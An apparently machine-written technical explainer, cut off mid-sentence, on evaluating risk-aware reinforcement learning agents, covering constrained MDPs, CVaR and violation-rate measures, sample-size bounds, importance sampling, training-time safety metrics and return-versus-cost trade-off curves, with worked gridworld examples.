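# Evaluating risk-aware reinforcement learning agents in gridworlds, continuous control and language-model tasks

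## What a risk-aware agent is and what its evaluation measures

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action, then observes the new state and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, usually a set of action probabilities for each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end point or a time limit, and the agent's return is the total reward it collects in that episode. Training changes the policy to raise the average return.

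A risk-aware agent learns to earn return while limiting harm, including harm that is rare and severe. These aims often conflict. The shortest path may lead through a hazard, and the fullest answer to a question may contain dangerous information. An evaluation measures how much performance the agent gives up and how much safety it gains in exchange.

### Return, cost and budget

Most research on risk-aware agents records harm in a signal separate from the reward, called the cost. For example, a robot might incur a cost of 1 for each time step it spends inside a hazard and 0 otherwise, and the episode's cost is the sum. A designer could instead include harm in the reward, but would then have to decide in advance how many points to deduct for a collision. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robots, gives this burden as a reason for stating safety as an explicit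 limit.

The usual mathematical model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward function, a cost function and a budget $d$, which is the amount of cost the agent may incur. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.) Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$ and $J_C(\pi)$ for its expected cost per episode. The agent's problem is then to maximise expected return subject to expected cost at most $d$:

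$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) sets $d$ at 25 for episodes of up to 1,000 steps, so an agent that incurs one unit of cost per unsafe step may average 25 unsafe steps per episode. The formula does not reward reducing cost further below this budget, so an agent with return 30 and cost 24 ranks above one with return 29 and cost 3.

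A limit on expected cost is one way to write the constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes six others, including a cap on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state and a requirement that every episode stay within budget with probability one.

### One task from each domain

A gridworld is a board of squares on which the agent moves one square at a time. For example, the agent might have to carry a parcel from one corner to the opposite corner, losing a point with each step. It can cross a row of wet squares, where it sometimes slips and breaks the parcel, or take a dry route twice as long. The return is the agent's total points, and the cost is the number of breakages. An evaluator can calculate the best possible policy on a board this small and compare the agent with it.

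In continuous control, the agent sets the movements of a simulated robot. The CRAX task Point Goal rewards a small rolling robot for reaching one goal region after another in an arena full of hazards. Tomilin and colleagues plotted single episodes of two agents on this task. An agent trained on reward alone went straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals. An agent trained with CRPO, a method that switches to reducing cost whenever estimated cost exceeds the budget, went around most of the hazards and reached 31. The reward-only agent is an unconstrained reference agent, used to estimate roughly how much return is available when safety is ignored.

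A language model fits the same scheme. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats the prompt and the text written so far as the state, the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action, and one response as an episode. If a user asks which cleaning products are unsafe to mix, a clear warning earns reward, while a recipe for poisonous gas incurs cost. A refusal incurs no cost but leaves the user without the warning. Wachi and colleagues describe balancing helpfulness against harm as an emerging use of safe reinforcement learning.

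### Average cost and tail cost

A budget on average cost does not determine how harm is distributed across episodes. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well under a budget of 25, yet one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, picks out those bad episodes. At level $\alpha$ it is the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes:

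$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F_C^{-1}(u)\,du$$

Here $C$ is the cost of an episode and $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is its quantile function, which gives the cost that a fraction $u$ of episodes do not exceed. In the example, CVaR is 100 at $\alpha=0.1$ and 50 at $\alpha=0.2$. At $\alpha=1$ it averages all episodes, so it equals the ordinary mean, 10. In practice an evaluator estimates CVaR from a finite sample of episodes, and the estimate uses fewer of them as $\alpha$ gets smaller.

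Papers define $\alpha$ differently, so its values can't be compared directly. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) and *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) use it for a confidence level, so $\alpha=0.9$ means averaging the worst 10 per cent. Tetteh and Fleming use it for the fraction averaged, so they write the same quantity as $\alpha=0.1$. Using 0.9 in their convention would average the worst 90 per cent of episodes and give something close to the mean.

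A CVaR limit is always at least as strict as a limit of the same size on the mean, because the average over the worst episodes cannot be lower than the average over all episodes. If CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ is no more than 25, fewer than one episode in ten can exceed 25. For some uses, even that is too many. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) give the example of landing an aircraft, where a 0.99 probability of success may not be enough.

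A toy problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows the difference between limiting damage in every episode and limiting it on average. Each move to the left brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and a move to the right ends both. If no episode may exceed 5 units of damage, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right. If only the expected damage must stay at or below 5, an optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. Both policies average 5 units of reward and 5 of damage. Under the random policy, however, the number of left moves follows a geometric distribution, which implies that about 16 per cent of episodes bring 10 or more units of damage and that the CVaR of damage at $\alpha=0.1$ is about 17.6, compared with 5 under the deterministic policy.

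### How methods make an agent risk-aware

The simplest method subtracts cost from reward at a fixed rate, which the designer again has to guess, and then trains as usual. The agent learns to trade reward against cost, but the calculation doesn't include the budget, so nothing keeps cost below it.

A Lagrangian method adjusts the rate during training. The policy maximises $J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-d)$, where the multiplier $\lambda$ is the current price of cost, and the price moves according to a rule that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as

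$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\bigr)$$

with $\eta$ as the step size. Cost above the budget raises the price, and cost below it lets the price fall, at the lowest to zero. As Tetteh and Fleming point out, only the mean enters this rule: two policies with the same average cost produce the same update however different their worst episodes are. They add that with neural networks the procedure does not guarantee even the limit on the mean.

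Sootla and colleagues instead add the remaining budget to the agent's state. This budget starts at $d$ and shrinks as the agent incurs cost. Once it falls below zero, a large penalty replaces the normal reward. The agent can therefore act boldly while it has budget to spare and carefully when it has little, just as the counting policy's action in the toy problem depends on how many times it has already gone left. The penalty is meant to keep every episode within budget, but the proof of equivalence requires an infinite penalty and a working system uses a finite one. Because the starting budget is an input, training with randomly drawn budgets can produce one policy that works for a range of budgets.

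The remaining approach puts CVaR itself into the training problem, either as a limit on the worst costs or as an objective to maximise over the worst returns. Chow and colleagues used a limit, enforced with a Lagrangian multiplier, so the approaches overlap. Tail objectives are harder to train on. The basic learning rule that *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) builds on uses only episodes with returns at or below the $\alpha$-quantile, so at $\alpha=0.1$ about nine in ten episodes don't affect the update. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) also notes that the best policy may have to depend on the episode's history as well as the current state.

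### What "risk" refers to

"Risk" refers to at least four quantities in the literature, so an evaluator has to find out which one a method's designers mean before choosing a test.

In constrained reinforcement learning, risk means the safety cost, such as collisions, falls or harmful answers. In work on the CVaR of return, it means the chance of a bad result on the task, with no separate signal for harm. *Reward Redistribution* maximises the average of the lowest returns, and Chow and colleagues tested their method on online advertising, where the risk limit kept worst-case revenue above a company's target. Steadier returns are useful, but they are evidence of safety only if the reward already accounts for harm.

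Zhang and colleagues treat risk as a language model's drift from its reference model, a fixed copy of the model as it was before training. Their method builds on direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. It penalises drift token by token, using CVaR-type measures, because they argue that a large departure usually means a loss of reasoning ability. This is a reasonable concern about fine-tuning, but it is separate from harm. If the reference model readily gives dangerous instructions, a trained model that stays close to it will score well on drift and remain dangerous.

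Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, want more risk. Their complaint is that a pre-trained model begins with strong habits, and ordinary training sharpens those habits where it ought to find new solutions. For each prompt they replace the average reward with

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\beta r}\bigr]$$

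where $r$ is the reward of a response. As $\beta$ approaches zero this becomes the mean reward; for large positive $\beta$ it approaches the highest reward and for large negative $\beta$ the lowest. In a demonstration with 100 possible actions, they started the policy on an action worth 0.6 when another was worth 1.0. Training on the mean stayed at 0.6, and training with $\beta$ at 4 or above reached 1.0. The same formula would yield a cautious agent if $\beta$ were negative, but the authors use positive values and judge success on mathematics problems, partly by whether at least one of several attempts is correct. No harm enters the measurement at all.

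The ambiguity is old. Wachi and colleagues note that García and Fernández's 2015 survey already separated constrained criteria from worst-case and risk-sensitive ones.

### Why one point cannot rank two methods

Suppose method A produces an agent with return 30 and cost 40, and method B an agent with return 24 and cost 20. A has the higher return but B is safer, so ranking them requires a choice that these results don't provide, either how much return a unit of cost should cancel or how much cost is acceptable. If each unit of cost cancels 0.3 units of return, the two methods tie. A is better if it cancels less, and B is better if it cancels more. With a cost limit of 25, only B qualifies, while with a limit of 50 both qualify and A ranks first because its return is higher.

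They also reflect the settings each method happened to use. Under a tighter budget, A might reach return 26 at cost 20, matching B's safety with a higher return. Results can shift even under the same budget, because the multiplier's starting value affects the trade-off a Lagrangian method makes between return and cost, as *SHAPO* (2026) notes.

The remedy is to run each method at several risk settings and plot performance against safety. Each method's results form its trade-off curve. Depending on the method, the setting may be the penalty rate, the budget $d$, the budget in the agent's starting state, or $\alpha$. If method A's curve shows a higher return than method B's at every level of cost, A is the better choice whatever the budget. If the curves cross, the choice depends on whether the budget is above or below the cost at which they cross. The frontier consists of the points that no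 other point beats on one axis without losing on the other. Evaluators sometimes condense it into a single score, the hypervolume.

The shape of the curve also shows things that a test at a single budget would miss. Tomilin and colleagues trained a Lagrangian agent at budgets of 15, 25 and 35, and found that tightening the budget from 25 to 15 lost much more return than loosening it to 35 gained. At the cautious end of the curve, low cost can mean only that the agent has stopped doing its task, as when a robot stays parked or a language model refuses every request. Tetteh and Fleming therefore interpret tail cost only alongside return from the same episodes.

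A trade-off curve also depends on which cost measure is on the safety axis. The policy with 90 harmless episodes and ten costly ones has a mean cost of 10 but a CVaR of 100 at $\alpha=0.1$, so it meets a budget of 25 on the first measure and exceeds it on the second.

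## Measuring safety by average cost, violation rate and tail cost

Suppose agent A has a cost of 10 in every episode, while agent B has a cost of 0 in 95 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 200 in the other five. Both average 10, so both meet a mean-cost budget of 25. Whether they are equally safe depends on what the cost measures. They may be if it measures wear on a gripper, but B is much worse if a cost of 200 means that a robot has pinned someone against a wall.

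| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 10 | 10 |
| Violation rate, limit of 25 | 0% | 5% |
| 90% quantile of cost | 10 | 0 |
| 99% quantile of cost | 10 | 200 |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| CVaR at α = 0.01 | 10 | 200 |

### Mean episodic cost

Mean cost is the usual starting point, because most methods constrain it and most published results include it. The evaluator runs the trained agent for multiple episodes and averages their costs. Mean cost is the right measure when harm adds up. If each unit of cost is a litre of spilled fuel, a fleet of A's and a fleet of B's spill the same amount over a year.

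An agent can meet a limit on average cost even if some episodes are dangerous, because safe episodes offset them. Sootla and colleagues built a balancing task with a two-part pole in which doing the task well tends to raise the safety cost. A Lagrangian method and CPO (constrained policy optimisation, which applies the limit at each policy update) both kept the average cost within the limit, but they favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Costs therefore varied widely between episodes, even though the pole's motion was deterministic.

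Mean cost can also be low because episodes are short. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) gives the example of a hopping robot with a speed limit, whose episode ends early if it falls. In the first third of training, a Lagrangian agent had a lower cost per episode than another agent, but its episodes were much shorter. Evaluators should therefore report episode length alongside mean cost wherever episodes can end early.

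### Violation rate and cost quantiles

The violation rate is the share of episodes in which cost exceeds a stated limit. For a language model, it is usually the share of responses that a judge, often another model, labels harmful, so the judge's errors add to the sampling error. The measure is easy to explain, and it distinguishes A from B at a limit of 25.

The violation rate does not depend on how far an episode goes over the limit, so a cost of 26 counts the same as a cost of 200. It is also sensitive to the choice of limit. At a limit of 9, A violates in every episode and B still violates in only 5 per cent, which reverses their order. Reporting the rate at several limits avoids this problem.

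With a quantile, the evaluator fixes the share of episodes instead of the cost limit. A single quantile can be very misleading. B's 90% quantile is 0, which makes B look safer than A, but that quantile would still be 0 if the five bad episodes had a cost of 2,000 each.

A table that Sootla and colleagues published in 2022 shows why an evaluator needs more than one measure of safety. In the task, Car Goal, a simulated car must reach a goal beside an unsafe region. They set the cost budget at about the average cost of an agent trained on reward alone.

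| Method | Mean cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 19.88 | 52 | 68.02 |
| CPO | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| Lagrangian | 16.65 | 51 | 64.07 |
| Lagrangian with PID control | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| CVaR-Lagrangian | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

PID control is an engineering rule for adjusting the multiplier more smoothly. The three methods that limit mean cost all had a lower average cost than the reward-only agent, but at least a tenth of their episodes still cost about 50. Their worst episodes were hardly better than those of an agent that ignored safety. The CVaR-Lagrangian agent looks almost harmless on the mean and the 90% quantile, but at least 1% of its episodes cost 39 or more.

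The row of zeros for Sauté doesn't show its worst episodes. Its mean cost of 0.22 and 99% quantile of 0 imply that all the cost fell in the worst 1 per cent of episodes. If both figures come from the same pool, those episodes had an average cost of about 22, slightly over the budget.

For this comparison, Sootla and colleagues matched earlier work by using data recorded during training rather than testing saved agents separately. They also kept the unsafe region fixed, whereas similar tasks usually place hazards at random.

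### CVaR

CVaR depends on both how often bad episodes happen and how bad they are. To estimate it at α = 0.1, Tetteh and Fleming ran each trained agent for 100 episodes and averaged the ten most costly. A paper's code or estimator is a better guide to what α means than its definition. For instance, Sootla and colleagues define CVaR with a formula in which α = 0.01 would mean the worst 99 per cent of episodes, but their estimator averages the worst 1 per cent.

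Mean cost puts a ceiling on CVaR. Costs are never negative, so the worst fraction α of episodes cannot contribute more than the whole mean:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\alpha}$$

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) derives a version of this bound with an added term for estimation error. Even under the original bound, an agent that just meets a mean budget of 25 may have a CVaR as high as 250 at α = 0.1. Agent B's CVaR of 100 is exactly at the bound, since its mean cost of 10 divided by 0.1 is 100.

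Trained agents also come close to the maximum ratio of ten between CVaR and mean cost. On a task in which a robot pushes a box past hazards, Tetteh and Fleming measured a mean cost of 20 and a CVaR of 204 for one method, averaged over training runs. These figures give a ratio slightly above ten, so the mean must have been rounded down. A ratio this close to ten implies that almost all the cost came from the worst 10% of episodes. On a navigation task, CPO had a mean cost of 19, within the budget of 25, and a CVaR of 139.

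CVaR still combines the frequency and size of costs into one number. Agent B has a CVaR of 100 at α = 0.1, but so does an agent that incurs a cost of 100 in ten episodes out of a hundred, and so does one that incurs a cost of 1,000 in a single episode out of a hundred. Reporting CVaR at a second, smaller α distinguishes them. At α = 0.01, the three agents' CVaRs are 200, 100 and 1,000, respectively.

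Averaging CVaR over several trained agents can hide an unsafe agent, just as average cost can hide high-cost episodes. On the hopping task, agents trained with one Lagrangian method had an average CVaR of 18, under the budget of 25, but at least one agent exceeded the budget. Tetteh and Fleming therefore call a method safe only if every agent it trained is within budget.

They also warn against using a method's own CVaR estimate from training. That estimate often measures discounted future cost from a given state, so later harm counts for less. An evaluator should compute CVaR from the undiscounted costs of complete episodes run after training.

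### How many episodes an estimate needs

The probability that agent B has no disasters in twenty test episodes is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 per cent. Every measure in the opening table is then zero for B, and B appears safer than A.

In general, an agent with violation rate $p$ gets through $n$ independent episodes without a violation with probability $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below $p$, an evaluator needs enough clean episodes to bring this probability down to 0.05:

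$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\;\approx\;\frac{3}{p}$$

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate is below 5 per cent takes 59 episodes without a violation. It takes 299 for a rate below 1 per cent and 2,995 for a rate below 1 in 1,000. If one violation occurs, the last figure rises to about 4,700.

The calculation assumes that episodes are independent and resemble the conditions of use. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) also assumes independence when it models each test landing as safe or unsafe. It notes that this assumption holds when starting conditions and disturbances are drawn independently, and that correlated episodes need a different model. Three thousand runs from ten starting positions may therefore provide much less evidence than three thousand independent runs.

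CVaR is harder to estimate than the mean. With 20 episodes and α = 0.1, the estimate is the average cost of only the two worst episodes. For agent B, whose true CVaR is 100, the estimate is 0 with probability 36 per cent, 100 with probability 38 per cent and 200 with probability 26 per cent. With 100 episodes, the CVaR estimate is still typically off by about 43, while the estimate of the mean is typically off by about 4.

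Recent theory gives a guaranteed margin. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026), on planning when the agent cannot observe the full state, proves a bound for the cost of a single step, and the same reasoning applies to an episode's total. If costs lie in a range of width $\Delta$ and $\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha$ is the estimate from $N$ episodes, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

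$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \;\le\; \widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha+\frac{\Delta}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

For agent B, with costs between 0 and 200, 100 episodes and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is about 272, which is useless because the CVaR cannot exceed 200. Reducing the margin to 25 takes about 11,800 episodes. The bound is pessimistic because it must hold for every possible distribution of costs. It also requires the evaluator to know the largest possible cost. But the $1/\alpha$ factor reflects a real difficulty, because halving the tail fraction doubles the margin, and the evaluator then needs four times as many episodes to return it to its original size.

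Training on tail risk can also require more data. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) studies agents that apply CVaR at every step and shows that, in the worst case, the data needed to learn a near-optimal policy grows as the tail fraction shrinks.

### Sampling rare failures more often

Ordinary testing is impractical when failures are very rare. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives a failure rate of about 3.6 in 10,000 for a policy controlling the Go2 robot. At that rate, an evaluator would need roughly 2,800 runs to expect one failure and 280,000 to expect a hundred. Fifty physical trials would show no failures about 98 per cent of the time.

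Importance sampling reduces the number of runs. The evaluator deliberately tests dangerous situations more often than they occur in use, then gives each result a smaller weight to correct for it. If $P$ is the distribution of situations in use, $Q$ the distribution in testing, and $f(z)$ is 1 when situation $z$ leads to failure and 0 otherwise, then each tested situation $z_i$ has the weight $w_i=P(z_i)/Q(z_i)$. The estimated failure rate from $N$ tests is

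$$\hat\mu=\frac{w_1 f(z_1)+w_2 f(z_2)+\dots+w_N f(z_N)}{N}$$

Suppose agent B's disasters happen whenever it starts in one corner of the arena, which occurs in 5 per cent of episodes. An evaluator who starts half the test episodes there gives each of those episodes a weight of 0.05/0.5, or 0.1. Replacing $f$ with the cost gives an estimate of mean cost. With 20 episodes, this estimate is typically off by about 2.2, compared with 9.7 for ordinary sampling, and the chance of seeing no disasters falls from 36 per cent to about one in a million.

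However, the evaluator has to know about the corner. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used a program to find such corners for language models answering mathematics word problems. They wrote templates with varying names and numbers, giving about 100,000 versions of each problem, and counted a failure when the majority of several answers was wrong. The program first draws versions uniformly, then increases the probability of drawing names and numbers that appeared in failures, and repeats the process. It keeps sampling partly from the original distribution to prevent extreme weights.

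This worked because failures clustered. On one template, 82 per cent of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model run at low reasoning effort, occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer model answers than uniform sampling for the same precision. In another case, the reduction rose from only 3.7 times with four answers per vote to 16.4 times with sixteen, because voting removes random errors and leaves systematic ones. Uniform sampling needs about 10 million samples to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million.

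The experiments cover wrong arithmetic, so they do not show that harmful answers cluster in the same way. The search also learns only from failures, so a batch without any leaves the sampling distribution unchanged. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to measure. Importance sampling is therefore better for measuring a failure that the evaluator can already provoke than for showing that no failures exist. If $Q$ gives almost no weight to an unknown danger, the estimate will probably be too low but look precise.

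Evaluators should also distinguish measuring how often failures occur from searching for them. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) contrasts estimating failure probabilities with falsification, which looks for individual failures and usually covers only part of the failure space. If an attack succeeds in 40 per cent of attempts, evaluators can infer little about how often users will meet harm without knowing how common such situations are.

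### Safety during training

All the measures so far describe the finished agent. That is enough when the agent trains in a simulator, where a crash harms nobody, but a physical robot learning by trial and error or a system learning from live users can cause harm during training. An agent that keeps learning after deployment may never have a final version to test. Good final results also do not show that training was safe. Sootla and colleagues, for example, list violations during training as a problem that their method does not address.

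The simplest measure is the cost rate, the total cost during training divided by the number of steps. It counts every unsafe step, including those a budget would allow. But it does not show when the unsafe steps happened or whether they were clustered, and a long safe period at the end of training can offset a dangerous start.

Cumulative violation counts only cost above the budget. Tomilin and colleagues define it for CRAX as

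$$\mathrm{CumViol}(\pi)=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\bigl(\hat C^{\pi}(t)-d,\;0\bigr)\,dt$$

where $d$ is the budget, training runs from step $T_0$ to step $T_1$, and $\hat C^{\pi}(t)$ is the agent's measured episodic cost after $t$ steps. A score of 0 means that this cost never exceeded the budget. With a budget of 25, an agent that averages 50 for the first half of training and 10 for the second scores 0.5, and so does one that averages 37.5 throughout. Staying below the budget later does not cancel an earlier excess.

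Like the mean, the score can fail to reveal rare disasters. An agent that behaved like B throughout training, with a mean of 10 and a disaster in one episode out of twenty, would score 0. Dividing by $d$ also makes the formula unusable for a budget of zero, which is the natural choice when no violation is acceptable.

Tomilin and colleagues pair it with reward efficiency, which measures how early in training an agent performs well:

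$$\mathrm{RewEff}(\pi)=\frac{\text{average of }R_\pi(t)\text{ between }T_0\text{ and }T_1}{R_{\text{best}}}$$

Here $R_\pi(t)$ is the measured return after $t$ steps, and $R_{\text{best}}$ is the best final return among the compared methods, excluding the unconstrained reference agent. A method that reached the best return immediately and kept it would score 1, while one that rose to it linearly from zero would score 0.5. The score is relative, so adding a method with a final return above $R_{\text{best}}$ lowers the other methods' scores. Together, the two measures reveal a trade-off that final results don't show. In CRAX, the method with the highest average reward efficiency also had the highest cumulative violation on seven of eight tasks.

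Neither measure of training safety separates one long violation from many brief ones. Eckel and colleagues designed Expected Maximum Consecutive Cost steps, or EMCC, to do this. For each training episode $\tau$, they find the longest unbroken run of costly steps, $d_\tau^{\max}$, and divide it by the episode's length $l_\tau$. They take the largest result in each batch $D$ of episodes collected between policy updates, and then average over batches:

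$$\mathrm{EMCC}=\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau}\right]$$

A value of 0.5 means that the worst episode in a typical batch spent half its length in one continuous violation. To show how behaviour changes, Eckel and colleagues calculate EMCC separately for each third of training. They also use a CVaR version that averages only the highest 10 per cent of the batch values.

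They tested it partly on Circle2D, a small task of their own in which reward increases towards the centre of a circle that the agent must not enter. On its hardest level, CPO and WCSAC, a method that limits the CVaR of cost, had the same cost rate of 0.11. But CPO's EMCC fell from 0.47 in the first third of training to 0.20 in the last, while WCSAC's fell only from 0.56 to 0.50. After training, however, WCSAC's agents had almost no cost, while CPO's averaged 8.28 against a limit of 5. An evaluator would choose CPO for shorter violations during training and WCSAC for a safer final agent. These results average only three training runs per method.

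EMCC can also make an unsafe agent look safe. A Lagrangian agent on the same level had the lowest EMCC in the last two-thirds of training, 0.19, because it had learned a short route straight across the forbidden area. It incurred a cost of 9 per episode, well over the limit. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve, where such an agent shows a steady cost above the limit.

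Batch size also affects EMCC. In the Circle2D experiments, CPO collected ten episodes between updates and WCSAC collected one, and the maximum over ten episodes tends to be higher than the value for one. This makes CPO's lower EMCC more convincing, but it could distort comparisons in which the method with larger batches scores worse.

The measure also assumes that a long violation is worse than several short ones. That is reasonable for overheating, where damage builds up with exposure, but wrong for a robot that bumps into people, since five separate one-step collisions would score lower than one five-step collision.

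## Drawing and scoring a trade-off curve

Each point on a trade-off curve shows one agent's return and safety, measured on the same episodes. The safety axis can show mean cost, violation rate or CVaR, as long as the measure is the same for every point.

### Running the sweep

The evaluator first chooses a setting to vary, usually the budget, the penalty weight or the CVaR level α. A budget is the easiest to interpret because it has the same units as the cost. A penalty weight depends on the scales of both the reward and the cost. If a designer records time in a hazard in milliseconds instead of seconds, every cost becomes a thousand times larger, and the weight must be a thousand times smaller to produce the same agent.

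*A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this difficulty with a vacuuming robot that earns reward per square foot cleaned and uses energy measured in kilowatt-hours. The paper's method replaces the weights with a limit on how far each objective may change the policy in one update. An objective with a higher limit has more influence, and rescaling its reward does not change that influence. Running the method with different limits traces out a frontier.

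They also point out that budgets can be hard to set because designers often don't know in advance what level of cost is achievable. An unconstrained reference agent can guide the choice. If its mean cost is 60, a budget above 60 has little effect, so the evaluator can spread the budgets between 0 and 60. Penalty weights have no such range, and a first sweep over powers of ten (0.01, 0.1, 1, 10) is a sensible way to find one. In a sweep over α, the evaluator keeps the budget fixed and lowers α, but still plots all the agents on one safety axis, such as CVaR at α = 0.1, whatever level they trained with.

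The evaluator next trains an agent at each value. With six budgets and five seeds, this takes 30 training runs. Training a single policy that takes the setting as an input requires fewer runs. Sootla and colleagues trained such a policy with randomly drawn budgets, and developers can condition a language model on a risk setting in a similar way. The evaluator then tests the same policy at each setting.

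Evenly spaced settings rarely give evenly spaced points on the curve, so a second round of training may be needed to fill gaps. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) automate this in *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They train a few policies with fixed weights, then select those with the most distant neighbours on the frontier. They continue training from each of these, maximising one objective while keeping the others above a threshold. For a curve of return against cost, this amounts to adding budgets where the existing points are far apart.

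Each point's position should show the cost the agent attained, not its budget. Suppose an agent with a budget of 15 has a mean cost of 22 and a return of 60. Plotting it at 15 would suggest that an agent can earn a return of 60 at that cost, when this one exceeded its budget to do so. Tomilin and colleagues' three-budget sweep in CRAX would also need to be plotted by attained cost.

Results from the end of training can differ substantially from test results, so they are not a safe substitute. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on industrial planning and scheduling problems. It flagged any method whose final training and test results differed by more than 100 in absolute terms and by more than 30 per cent. Two methods had gaps this large in cost when scheduling compressor maintenance.

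The evaluator then removes the beaten points, which leaves the frontier. Keeping the beaten points on the plot in a lighter colour is useful because they show how often the method fails to reach its own frontier.

Finally, the evaluator should retest the agents left on the curve on fresh episodes, because removing beaten points favours agents with lucky estimates. Suppose ten settings produce agents with the same return and the same true mean cost of 25, and each cost estimate has a standard error of 3. On average, the lowest of the ten estimates will be about 20.4. The agent with that estimate appears to beat the other nine, and the curve shows a cost that none of them achieves. Retesting on fresh episodes removes this bias. The evaluator should report the new values even if one remaining agent now appears to beat another, since selecting again on the new results would bring back some of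 the bias.

Evaluating on fresh episodes does not correct for a lucky training run. *Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* (Zhao, Che and colleagues, 2026) plots the frontier from each method's best random seed, although its table averages five runs. The plotted frontiers are therefore probably better than a user would get from a single run.

### A route that no penalty weight selects

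The choice of setting can determine which points a sweep finds. Suppose the parcel-carrying agent earns 50 points for reaching the far corner and loses one point per step. On each wet square it has a 5 per cent chance of slipping and breaking the parcel. A slip does not end the episode, so the agent still collects its 50 points. The cost is 1 if the parcel breaks and 0 otherwise, so expected cost equals the violation rate. The agent can take any of three routes.

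| Route | Steps | Wet squares | Return | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6 | 2 | 44 | 0.0975 |
| Middle | 8 | 1 | 42 | 0.05 |
| Dry | 10 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The short route's violation rate is $1-0.95^2$, the chance of at least one slip on two wet squares. All three routes are on the frontier, because moving to the next safer route lowers the return by two points.

Now suppose the evaluator sweeps a penalty weight $w$ and the agent maximises return minus $w$ times the violation rate. The middle route beats the dry route only if

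$$42-0.05w>40,\quad\text{so}\quad w<40$$

and it beats the short route only if

$$42-0.05w>44-0.0975w,\quad\text{so}\quad w>42.1$$

No weight satisfies both conditions. The agent takes the short route at weights below about 41.03 and the dry route at weights above that. However finely the evaluator spaces the weights, the sweep produces only two points, which makes it look as if nothing lies between a violation rate of zero and one of nearly 10 per cent.

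On a plot, the middle route falls just below the straight line joining the other two. A weighted sum can only select points on the outer edge of the frontier, so no weight makes it select the middle route. This depends on how the designer defines cost. If cost counted slips instead of broken parcels, the expected costs would be 0.1, 0.05 and 0, the three points would lie exactly on a line, and all three routes would tie at a weight of 40.

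A Lagrangian method with a budget of 0.05 has the same difficulty, since it also maximises a weighted sum at any moment. While the multiplier is below 41.03, the best response is the short route, which exceeds the budget and pushes the multiplier up. Once the multiplier passes 41.03, the best response is the dry route, and the multiplier falls. Training tends to switch between the two routes, and the saved agent may have learned either.

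Chebyshev scalarisation, a nonlinear scoring rule that covers frontiers with dents, can select the middle route. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2024) mention it in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. The rule compares each option with an ideal point, here a return of 44 with no violations, and picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. As fractions of the full range on each axis, the shortfalls in safety and return are 1 and 0 for the short route, 0 and 1 for the dry route, and about 0.51 and 0.5 for the middle route. With equal weights, the rule therefore selects the middle route.

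### Mixing two policies

The agent can also reach the gap by randomising between the outer routes. If it takes the short route with probability 0.05/0.0975, or about 0.513, and otherwise takes the dry one, its overall violation rate is 0.05. Its average return is

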